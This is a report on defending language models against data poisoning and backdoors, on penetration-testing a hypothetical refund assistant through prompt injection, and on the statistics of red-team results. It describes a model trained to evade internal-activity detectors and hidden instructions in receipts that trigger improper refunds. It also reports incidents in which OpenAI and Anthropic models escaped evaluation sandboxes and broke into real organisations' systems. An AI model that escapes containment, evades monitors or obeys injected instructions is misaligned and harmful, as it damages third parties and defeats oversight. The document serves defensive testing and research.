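Developers usually remove duplicates early. Hashes find exact copies, and software can find near copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. Removing both prevents an attacker from gaining influence by posting the same text thousands of times, but it is much less useful against documents that share an idea but few phrases. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write their poisoned documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles, so a search for near copies would probably have found little.

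A limit on how much text any one source may contribute forces an attacker to control more sources. If the hospital accepts at most 50 letters from each outside clinic, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned letters must get into at least five clinics. The limit has to apply to the amount of text as well as the number of documents, or the attacker can write longer letters. It is less of an obstacle on the open web, where attackers can buy expired domains cheaply. Limits also discard good data. A cap on letters from a specialist cancer clinic could remove most of the hospital's examples of a rare tumour. The Chinese standard requires several sources for each language and type of data, but one source could still supply nearly everything.

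Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest. A simple version might flag a letter with an odd mixture of characters. More advanced methods examine how a model processes each example internally, because a trigger may cause unusual activity even when the text looks normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several such methods on inputs to language models with known backdoors. It uses AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random bad example higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. On a trigger that depended on context, two standard detectors did little better than chance, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect.

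The researchers also tested a model deliberately trained to evade detectors that monitor internal activity. Their method, which does not rely on that activity, still separated the examples perfectly. This is encouraging, but the model was designed to evade older detectors, and an attacker who knew about the new method might be able to design a backdoor against it too. The tests also used inputs to models that already had a backdoor, so the scores do not measure how many poisoned documents the method would find in an unexamined web crawl.

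Classifiers use examples of known poison to flag similar documents, so they work best against known types of attack. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the more effective poison was ordinary prose, such as technical notes, which gave a classifier little to recognise. The trigger may also be absent from the data. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training data.

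Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned data. A weaker filter can still force the attacker to place more documents. If 250 documents must get through, the attacker has to place 2,500 when the filter removes 90% of poisoned ones and 25,000 when it removes 99%. These figures hold only if the attacker cannot predict which documents will pass. Somebody with a copy of the filter can test documents privately and publish only those it accepts, with almost no extra effort.

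False alarms are less of a problem when screening web-scale data than in most security work. Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 100,000 documents, and only about one in 400 of them would be poisoned. That is too many to investigate, but a developer with plenty of text can delete them all. The hospital can't discard flagged notes as freely, because the strangest-looking ones may belong to the patients with the rarest conditions.

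### Testing the trained model

An organisation that buys a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, studied this problem for several years in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computation and was arguably the programme's most successful method.

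Neither approach solves the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues warn that the traditional methods are computationally infeasible because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident when they learn misleading shortcuts from their data. If a tester finds an input that reliably makes the hospital's model fail, the fault is real but may be accidental.

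Some newer tests exploit models' memorisation of their training data. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, generates text from the suspect model without a prompt, in the hope that fragments of the poisoned data will come out. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, however, and a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

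How well this works also depends on the type of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an attempt to use unprompted text to find a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. The researchers tested only this first step, not the full scanner, but so little relevant text would give the scanner few clues.

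Testers who can only send prompts to a model have even less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two ways of searching six models for backdoors. Sending the same prompt repeatedly triggered a backdoor in one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. Feeding each answer back as the next prompt did so in 23. Neither method found anything in one of the six models, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

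Published error rates may also not hold for models trained differently. The test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of clean models. Its original false-alarm rate came from models all trained the same way, and it flagged two of six clean models trained with other settings. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms, and the test still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. Attempts to camouflage the backdoor did not affect the score, but they left unchanged the layers where the test found its strongest signal. An attacker who knew which layers those were could try to hide the changes there.

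### Removing a backdoor and retraining

When a test finds a backdoor, the hospital may hope to remove it without starting again. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that triggers worked 95% to 99% of the time before treatment. One version of its method cut this to between 1% and 4% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting normal text. Another cut it to below 1% with less damage. The developers ran these tests themselves, on triggers they chose. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because some of the weakness may remain and nobody can be certain that the model is clean.

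Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors either. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German weakened slowly over at least 1,700 additional training steps, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been introduced. The backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents persisted through three stages of clean training, which barely weakened the strongest of them.

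Retraining from a clean copy is more reliable, but a saved copy can pass tests without being clean. In Anthropic's charts for 250 poisoned documents, the models showed almost no response to the trigger until nearly halfway through training, when they had already read more than 100 of the documents. A developer could test a copy from that point with the correct trigger, see nothing wrong, and retrain from a partly poisoned model.

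If the poison came from one clinic's notes, the hospital can remove those notes and fine-tune the supplier's original model again. But if the backdoor was already in the supplier's model, repeating the fine-tuning would bring it back, so the hospital would need a corrected version from the supplier or a different model.

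## How a machine-learning system is penetration-tested

A penetration test is an authorised attack, within agreed limits, on the whole system around a model, including its servers, the documents it reads and the tools it can use. This is broader than a hospital's check of a purchased model for backdoors, which examines only the model.

Suppose an online retailer has a customer-service assistant that runs on another company's language model. Customers log in, describe a problem, and upload photos or receipts. The assistant searches a document store containing the returns policy, old support tickets and customers' uploads, and can issue refunds through a payment tool. The retailer allows a refund only if the order belongs to the logged-in customer, arrived within the last 30 days and was damaged. An employee must approve any refund above $100. The retailer hires testers to find out whether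 a dishonest customer could get a refund that these rules don't allow.

### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

The retailer could start with a vulnerability scan, which is cheaper. In a scan, software compares a system with a list of known weaknesses, such as an outdated code library or an administration page without a password. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) describes a broader vulnerability assessment, which adds an inventory of the data and models and a review of the existing safeguards but does not attack anything. The assessment might reveal that the payment tool uses an old library, but not whether anybody could use the fault to take money, which penetration testers would try to do.

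In Harguess and Ward's scheme, a red team engagement goes further than a penetration test, which usually covers only a few named components. The red team chooses a goal, often works without the defenders' knowledge, and may use any method a real attacker might, within legal and ethical limits. For example, it might phone the staff who approve large refunds and pretend to be a manager.

Other specialists use the terms differently. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, runs an online collection called the AI Exchange. Its page *AI security testing* uses "pentesting" for conventional security tests and "AI red teaming" for simulated attacks on models, but it also describes penetration tests of agents that include attacks on the model's reasoning. NVIDIA's "AI red team" covers everything from server flaws to harmful uses of a model.

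Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most of what companies call AI red teaming is too narrow. They describe red teaming as questioning a plan's assumptions, which should start before anyone builds the system. Such a red team might ask whether the retailer should let a language model issue refunds at all, whereas penetration testers take that decision as given. A company that orders "AI red teaming" could receive a list of offensive answers, an attack on its servers or a critique of the whole project, so the contract should describe the work.

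### Planning the test

#### Authorisation and scope

The testers first get written permission, because attacking a system without it could be a crime. The retailer can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The cloud host, the payment processor and the company that supplies the model would each have to agree separately before the testers could attack their systems.

A conventional authorisation lists servers, accounts and applications. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that it should also list the behaviour testers may try to change. The retailer would have to decide whether testers may plant documents in the search store, invent support tickets and trigger refunds. Without that permission, they could spend the whole test on the servers and miss the main ways of making the assistant fail.

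Harguess and Ward say such tests are usually run on a copy to avoid damaging the working model or exposing users' data. The retailer's copy would contain invented customers and a payment account that moves no money. The AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live system. An attack might work on a copy with an older model but fail on the real assistant, or the reverse.

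The team can take its list of tests from the AI Testing Guide, the first version of which OWASP (2025) published in November 2025. The guide provides repeatable test cases for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. It has separate tests for prompt injection in general and for indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text is in content the model reads. It also covers bias, false statements and other problems that are not strictly security issues, so the retailer has to decide which tests to pay for.

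The AI Exchange gives more help with method, setting out the steps from defining objectives to retesting, with extra procedures for agents and for systems that search documents. It also recommends that testers set a minimum coverage in advance and report anything they did not test as a finding, so that the retailer would learn from the report if nobody had tried attacks through scanned receipts.

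#### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker the testers will imitate. Here, the attacker is a customer with an ordinary account who can send messages, upload files and open new chats, but cannot edit the returns policy or access the model weights. A second threat model might cover an employee who can edit help articles. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that a finding is weak if it depends on access the attacker would not have. For example, testers who changed the weights directly would learn little about what a dishonest customer could do.

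The testers can turn this description into a list of attacks using ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at that stage, and includes mitigations and case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed totals of 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. That release also introduced a rating of the evidence for each technique. A "feasible" technique, for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. A team with only two weeks could start with techniques that have stronger evidence.

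*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and that a joint project with industry contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The project has also begun to write software that runs practice attacks, including prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, which is close to the retailer's case. Testers can learn from ATLAS what attackers do, but, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out, it does not define success against a particular system.

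#### How much the testers know

Testers who have only a customer's account learn what an outsider could achieve in the same time, but they spend much of that time guessing. If the retailer also gives them the assistant's instructions, the payment tool's specifications and the logs, they can find more faults per day and see why an attack failed. As a compromise, they can attack from customer accounts while reading the logs. They need at least two accounts to check whether one customer can reach another's data.

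The AI Exchange recommends sending attacks through the interface that the live system uses rather than straight to the model. Otherwise the test would leave out the filters between the interface and the model.

### Carrying out the attacks

Before attacking, the testers make some ordinary requests. A customer with a broken kettle that arrived last week should get a refund, and one whose kettle arrived 90 days ago should not. If the assistant refunds the second customer without any attack, the date limit never worked.

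#### Servers and document search

Much of the infrastructure test would be the same for any web shop. The testers look for exposed passwords, missing updates and flaws in the software that opens uploaded PDFs. Machine learning adds some tools that security staff may not know well. For example, NVIDIA's team has warned that MLflow, a program for managing models, had no authentication by default, so anyone who could reach a default installation over the network could use it. The testers also check whether an attacker who controls the assistant's behaviour could make it suppress or alter the logs, which the retailer would need to investigate a theft.

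Document search is a second way into the model, so the testers examine it separately. They first upload a file containing a harmless marker phrase through the same form that customers use, and check whether the assistant's search finds it. They then test whether the model follows instructions in a file. Without the first step, they could not tell whether the model had resisted an attack or had never received it.

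Next, the testers query the search index directly with each customer's credentials. If one customer's query returns another's receipt, the system has failed even if the assistant declines to repeat the contents, because the search should not have returned the receipt at all. The testers can also forge a file's author or date to see whether the assistant gives it more weight, and delete a file to see whether it disappears from the index and any stored search results.

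#### The model

The testers attempt prompt injection by typing hostile instructions into the chat and hiding others in receipts or tickets. The AI Exchange suggests starting from published collections of attacks and adapting them to the system, since a ready-made attack may try to elicit offensive language when the retailer is worried about losing money. Testers also rephrase or encode attacks that failed, to learn whether a filter detects the attack itself or only its original wording.

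Some attacks take several messages. A model that refuses a request in the first message may comply after ten messages that each change the framing slightly, so the testers test single messages and long conversations separately. They also fill the conversation with so much text that earlier instructions may lose their effect. In another test, they interrupt the payment tool halfway through a task.

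If the assistant judges damage from photos, the testers can attempt evasion by altering a photo of an intact kettle until the model classifies it as broken. They might also try to copy the model through repeated queries, or use separate methods to recover personal data it memorised in training.

#### The payment tool and the people who approve refunds

The most useful test may bypass the model. The AI Exchange recommends sending requests directly to the service that checks and carries out the assistant's actions. Suppose the testers do this, and the refund service rejects an unapproved $400 refund and a refund on another customer's order. But it pays a refund on an order from 90 days ago, even though the retailer's limit is 30 days. The retailer evidently put that limit only in the assistant's written instructions, so a successful prompt injection could remove it.

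Staff approval needs testing too. An employee who sees only the assistant's summary of a claim may approve whatever it recommends, so an attacker who can change the summary can influence the employee. The testers could mark claims as urgent, or submit so many that staff stop reading them carefully. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that human approval is a stronger safeguard when the person has time to disagree and sees independent evidence, which here would be the original photo and order record.

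Penetration-testing a machine-learning system requires people who understand attacks on ordinary software and people who understand models. NVIDIA puts both on the same or neighbouring teams. It reports that its security testers have since contributed to academic papers, and its data scientists have received credit for finding software vulnerabilities.

### Recording, repairing and retesting

Suppose the testers upload a receipt containing a hidden instruction, then ask the assistant about an undamaged kettle that arrived 90 days ago. The assistant refunds the $80 price in 14 of 50 runs.

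In a conventional test, the same steps against the same software usually give the same result, so one clear demonstration is often enough. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. The AI Exchange therefore tells testers to report how often an attack succeeded, not just whether the system passed. Testers need statistics to judge how much 50 runs can prove.

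The testers also have to record the conditions of an attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list the model version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved, the randomness setting, the tool permissions and every tool call, along with the results of ordinary runs for comparison. Reporting only that the testers "fooled the model" would not help the retailer repeat the attack or work out where to stop it.

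An attack can also partly succeed. Harguess and Ward give the example of an attack that lowers a model's accuracy by 10%. Whether that matters depends on what the model is for. If altered photos made the assistant misjudge damage slightly more often, the retailer would have to estimate how much money it could lose.

The AI Exchange ranks findings by how far the agent acts on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anybody can undo it. An $80 refund is a small loss that the company may be able to recover. The problem is more serious if the hostile receipt stays in the shared document store and appears in other customers' chats. A low success rate does little to reduce the risk, because a customer whose attack fails can open another chat and try again.

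#### Choosing a repair

Part of the weakness comes from the model's learned behaviour, which nobody can correct just by editing code. The retailer could filter uploads for suspicious text or ask the supplier for a model with more training against such attacks. Either measure might reduce the 14 successful attacks to three or four, but would not guarantee zero.

The retailer can better enforce the date limit by adding a check to the refund service that refuses refunds for orders older than 30 days, whatever the assistant requests. The check is ordinary code, so no wording in a receipt can change it.

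Damage claims are harder to check, because the retailer uses a model to avoid writing rules for every kind of damage. The retailer can limit the number of refunds per customer, have staff look at the photos in a sample of claims, and stop the assistant from searching one customer's uploads during another's chat. These measures reduce the loss and make abuse easier to notice, though some dishonest claims will still succeed.

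It helps to find a step that many attacks share. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for techniques that attackers depend on. In the retailer's system, every attempt to steal a refund through the assistant must end in a request to the refund service, whether it began in a chat, a receipt or a photo, so that service is a good place for strict checks.

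#### Testing again

After the repair, the testers repeat the original attack under the same conditions and then try new versions of it. If the retailer has only blocked the phrase they used, a different phrase will probably work. They also repeat the ordinary requests, because a filter that stops the attack may also reject unusual receipts from honest customers.

The results go out of date quickly. The supplier may update the model, or the retailer may rewrite the instructions or connect another tool, and any of these changes could bring back an old weakness or add a new one. The AI Exchange recommends running tests regularly, and at least before deployment. The retailer can save the successful attacks and rerun them automatically whenever something changes, but it will still need people to look for attacks that nobody has tried.

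### Harm without a compromised server

In the kettle test, the assistant sent the refund with its own legitimate authority. Nobody stole a password, ran code on a server or used an account without permission. Computer scientists call this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program with special privileges misuses them on behalf of somebody who lacks them. A retailer that counted only stolen data and captured servers might conclude that no breach had occurred.

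Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed a different criterion in July 2026. They count a system as penetrated if an attacker, with the access stated in the threat model, can make its AI violate an operational objective, which is an outcome or limit that the system should maintain even under attack. The retailer has to write specific objectives before the test, such as "The assistant issues no refund for goods delivered more than 30 days ago". "The assistant is trustworthy" would be too vague.

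The testers then work backwards from the objective to identify the behaviour that could break it, the inputs through which an attacker could influence that behaviour, and the results that would count as failure. After running the attacks, they report each step from the attacker's action to the broken objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes, which might look like this for the retailer.

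| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A hidden instruction in a receipt repeatedly leads the assistant to refund an order outside the 30-day limit |
| Conditional penetration | The attack works only when the assistant can search old support tickets |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The hidden instruction changes the assistant's answers but produces no improper refund |
| Model failure unrelated to security | The assistant misreads a date and refunds an honest customer who did not qualify |
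| No observed penetration | None of the attacks in the test produces an improper refund |

Under this scheme, the kettle refund is a security finding and not just a sign that the model needs more training. The scheme also discourages exaggeration, because a strange answer counts as penetration only if an attacker caused it and it violated an objective. The last outcome applies only to the attacks that the testers tried.

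The approach overlaps with conventional testing, however, because security testers already look for flaws in business logic, such as a web shop that pays customers who order a negative number of items. That flaw, too, can be exploited without compromising a server. The proposal adds a way to handle behaviour that no programmer wrote and that may appear in only some runs.

A harder case is a lying customer who sends a genuine photo of somebody else's broken kettle and gets a refund from the assistant. She is an attacker with realistic access, and she caused the refund. She has penetrated the system if the objective is "no refunds for undamaged goods", but not if it is "refunds only where the evidence meets the policy". An experienced human clerk might have paid her too. Under the proposal, much of the decision therefore depends on whoever writes the objectives. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge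 that specifying them is an unsolved research problem, partly because it involves judgments about what a system ought to do.

The formal definition also has a gap. It requires the attacker to induce some behaviour by the AI, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe conventional penetration as a special case of it. But an intruder could copy the retailer's customer database through an unpatched server without affecting the assistant. Read literally, the definition would exclude this attack, one of the worst that could happen to the retailer. Allahbakhsh and colleagues insist elsewhere that testers should keep examining the servers and data, so the gap is probably a fault in the wording.

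The retailer can avoid it by counting an attack as successful if it either compromises a protected resource or breaks a stated objective. This rule seems sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to better tests. Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical assistant for security analysts and report no trial on a real system.

### Keeping the test contained

The rules of engagement set limits on the testers, such as permitted hours and forbidden methods, and should also specify how to keep the test's effects inside the test environment. In the retailer's copy, the payment tool moves no money and outgoing emails reach nobody. The network blocks every connection the test does not need. When the test ends, the testers remove the files they planted and confirm that the assistant's search no longer finds them.

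Containment matters more when an AI agent carries out the attacks, because the agent can take many steps before a person reviews any of them. In 2026, two developers disclosed that models had reached real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. These models were the attackers, unlike the retailer's assistant, which is the target.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, worked their way to a machine with internet access,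 and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database. They also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were playing capture the flag (eWeek, *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured*, 2026). In this exercise, the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic found the incidents among 141,006 test runs, in environments that should have been isolated and had only fictional targets (Paganini, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, 2026). An outside company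 had provided the test environment, and a misunderstanding with it had left internet access available (Valverde, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, 2026). Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations and notified the organisations.

Network isolation failed differently in the two cases. Anthropic's tests lacked a barrier that should have been there. Before a test starts, an evaluator can check for the barrier by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, rather than relying on a partner's assurance. OpenAI had a barrier, but its one opening depended on software that the models were able to break. When a test measures the ability to find unknown flaws, any software at the boundary may become a target. Copying the necessary packages into the environment beforehand and then removing the connection would have closed that route.

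Authorisation also failed. OpenAI could permit attacks on its own test machines but not on Hugging Face, and a publicly visible password does not give anyone permission to use it. A human tester who recognises a real company's login page can stop and call the client. Paganini reports that the three Claude models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real, so evaluators cannot count on a model to stop. The network has to enforce the written scope, for example by allowing connections only to listed addresses.

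*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices are meant to help them prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report such incidents.

Detection helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the people on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The retailer can make that decision easier by agreeing in advance when to stop. The testers would halt at once if they saw a connection to an unlisted address, a real customer's data or a real payment. Anyone on call should be able to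 stop the test without asking a manager, and the test should resume only after somebody finds the cause and closes the route.

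## How much a penetration test proves

If a hidden instruction in a receipt gets the retailer's assistant to issue one improper refund, the assistant has a weakness, even if every later attempt fails. The testers only have to check that they scored the result correctly and that a real customer could have made the same attempt. A test in which every attack fails proves less. It puts an upper limit on how often similar attacks could succeed, and that limit depends on how many attempts the testers made.

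### What 300 failed attempts can show

The retailer now enforces its 30-day limit in ordinary code, but the model still judges whether goods are damaged. Suppose the testers try 300 times to get a refund for an undamaged kettle and fail every time. If each attempt independently has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1% and smaller when *p* is larger. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate, because a higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. If all *n* attempts fail, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is about 6% for 50 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000.

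A 1% success rate may still be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the retailer blocks an account after five rejected claims, the probability per account falls to about 5%, though an attacker can open more accounts.

Small samples also make fixes hard to judge. The hidden instruction in the original kettle test worked in 14 of 50 runs (28%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 42%. If a new filter cut the count to 10 in 50, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

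### Why real attempts do not fit the formula

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are neither. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every forged receipt works 1% of the time, or that one receipt in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the first case, an attacker who submits the same receipt 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the second, repeating a randomly chosen receipt fails 99% of the time, but trying each of the 100 receipts once always succeeds.

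Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this variation. They studied jailbreaks and gave each harmful request its own probability of success. If *S*(*n*) is the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after *n* attempts each, they estimate the share after a larger number *N* as

1 − *S*(*N*) ≈ (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α

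where α depends on how the successes are spread across the requests. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% will have succeeded after 1,000. In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong.

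The fitted α applies only to the set of requests, attack method and scoring method it was fitted on. The formula also assumes that the attacker keeps making the same kinds of attempt. A real attacker drops what fails and works on what nearly succeeded. They may also know methods that nobody in the test thought of, and no statistical formula can correct for those.

### The agent-hijacking evaluation of January 2025

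An early government experiment showed how much the choice of attacks matters. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute, describes its tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and a bank. In each scenario, the agent encounters a prompt injection while working on a legitimate task.

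The strongest attack that came with the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to write new attacks against this model. On the tasks they had kept back for the final test, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

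CAISI then repeated its attacks 25 times for five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Since the average reached only 80%, the attacks must have failed nearly every time on some combinations of tasks. The five tasks also differed greatly in seriousness, from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program, so the average could hide a high success rate on the most dangerous one.

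These figures come from tests of one model in simulated environments, and developers have long since replaced that model. The experiment is still a useful warning about method, because a team that stopped at 11% would have badly underestimated the risk.

### Larger tests since then

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, has since recruited far more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in March and April 2025 that covered 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer.

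Participants in the competition broke every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that participants would have found more in a longer competition.

Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. This claim seems too strong because the bound holds only for attackers no more capable than the participants.

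The result of a penetration test depends on how capable the attacker is. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) that attacks from the Gray Swan competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then ran an automated attacker, which adapts to the target model's responses, in 100 simulated scenarios. When the attacker ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, it failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When it ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320.

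The 3/*n* rule would put the share of vulnerable scenarios below about 3% if there were no successful attacks in 100 scenarios. That bound may have been sound for the weaker attackers, but it was far too low for the strongest one. The experiment was also limited because the team switched off the defences outside the model, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. A model might recognise and refuse harmful actions more often than these.

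### Who should make the attacks

#### Automated tools and people

Software can make thousands of attack attempts, repeat each one exactly and run again after every update. But OWASP warns that many tools for evasion attacks implement only published methods, and that some harmful outputs need a person or another model to recognise them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences tested only against fixed attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them.

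People inventing their own attacks do better than a fixed list of attacks, as the rise from 11% to 81% shows, but their skill varies enormously. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of them each came from a single participant. The number of testers is therefore a poor measure of effort, because ten average testers may find less than one exceptional tester.

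The strongest automated attackers can now find weaknesses that earlier human attacks no longer reach. This does not prove that automated attackers are better than people, because Kurakin and colleagues did not give human testers the same scenarios. Different success criteria can also make a comparison unfair. In the human competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's legitimate task, but automated attacks did not have to meet this condition.

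The retailer may not be able to buy the strongest tools either, because most researchers keep adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues tried an open-source one against Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while a version of their own attacker succeeded in 6. For now, skilled people remain the retailer's best way to find new attacks.

#### In-house and independent teams

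The evidence on testers' independence is weaker. CAISI and its British partner were outsiders, and their attacks outperformed a set of published ones, but they were not compared with Anthropic's own testers. None of these tests gave an in-house team and an independent one the same target, time and access, so they cannot show which finds more vulnerabilities.

Test results show that access helps the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues let a weaker attacker read the target model's reasoning, which users normally cannot see. The share of scenarios in which the model resisted fell from 73% to 61% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 100% to 92% for Gemini 4 Argon. Developers' own teams have this access by default, but a supplier can also grant it to outsiders.

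In-house teams also know the system and can test it every week. But Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most employees who did red teaming had little expertise in languages, law or ethics. Employees may also hesitate to report that a colleague's product is unsafe.

Outside testers are not always fully independent. AI developers helped sponsor the later Gray Swan competition and design its scenarios. Anthropic, whose model did best, had proposed the competition. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, which reduced the risk of bias. The retailer could have its own staff run routine tests, then hire outsiders before major launches and give them the same access as staff.

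### What a test report should contain

The testers already record the conditions of each attack so that others can repeat it. A manager who reads only "no successful attacks" also needs to know how hard the testers tried and what they counted as success. The retailer's report might include the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's exact version number and the dates of the test |
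| Configuration | The assistant's instructions, tools, permissions and randomness setting, with upload filters on |
| Access level | Two customer accounts and read access to the logs |
| Number of attempts | 60 different receipts, five runs each |
| Attacker effort | Two experienced testers for ten days, plus a named automated tool |
| Scoring rule | An attack succeeds if the refund service pays for undamaged goods in at least one of five runs |
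| Untested areas | Receipts in other languages, and phone calls to the staff who approve refunds |
| Retest triggers | A new model version, tool, permission or document source, or six months without a test |

A count of attempts needs to include both the number of receipts and the number of runs on each. Sixty receipts with five runs each make 300 attempts, but if an attack that fails once on a receipt tends to fail every time, the test is closer to 60 independent attempts. If every attempt failed, the upper bound on the attack's success rate would be between 1% and 5%.

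The test's configuration can matter just as much. Using the same model to drive the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7.5% of scenarios in one experiment and about 89% in another. The first experiment used AgentDojo scenarios, with Google's external defences on and 25 attempts. The second used the team's own scenarios, with those defences off and 150 attempts. Because all three conditions changed, nobody can tell from these figures how much the defences helped.

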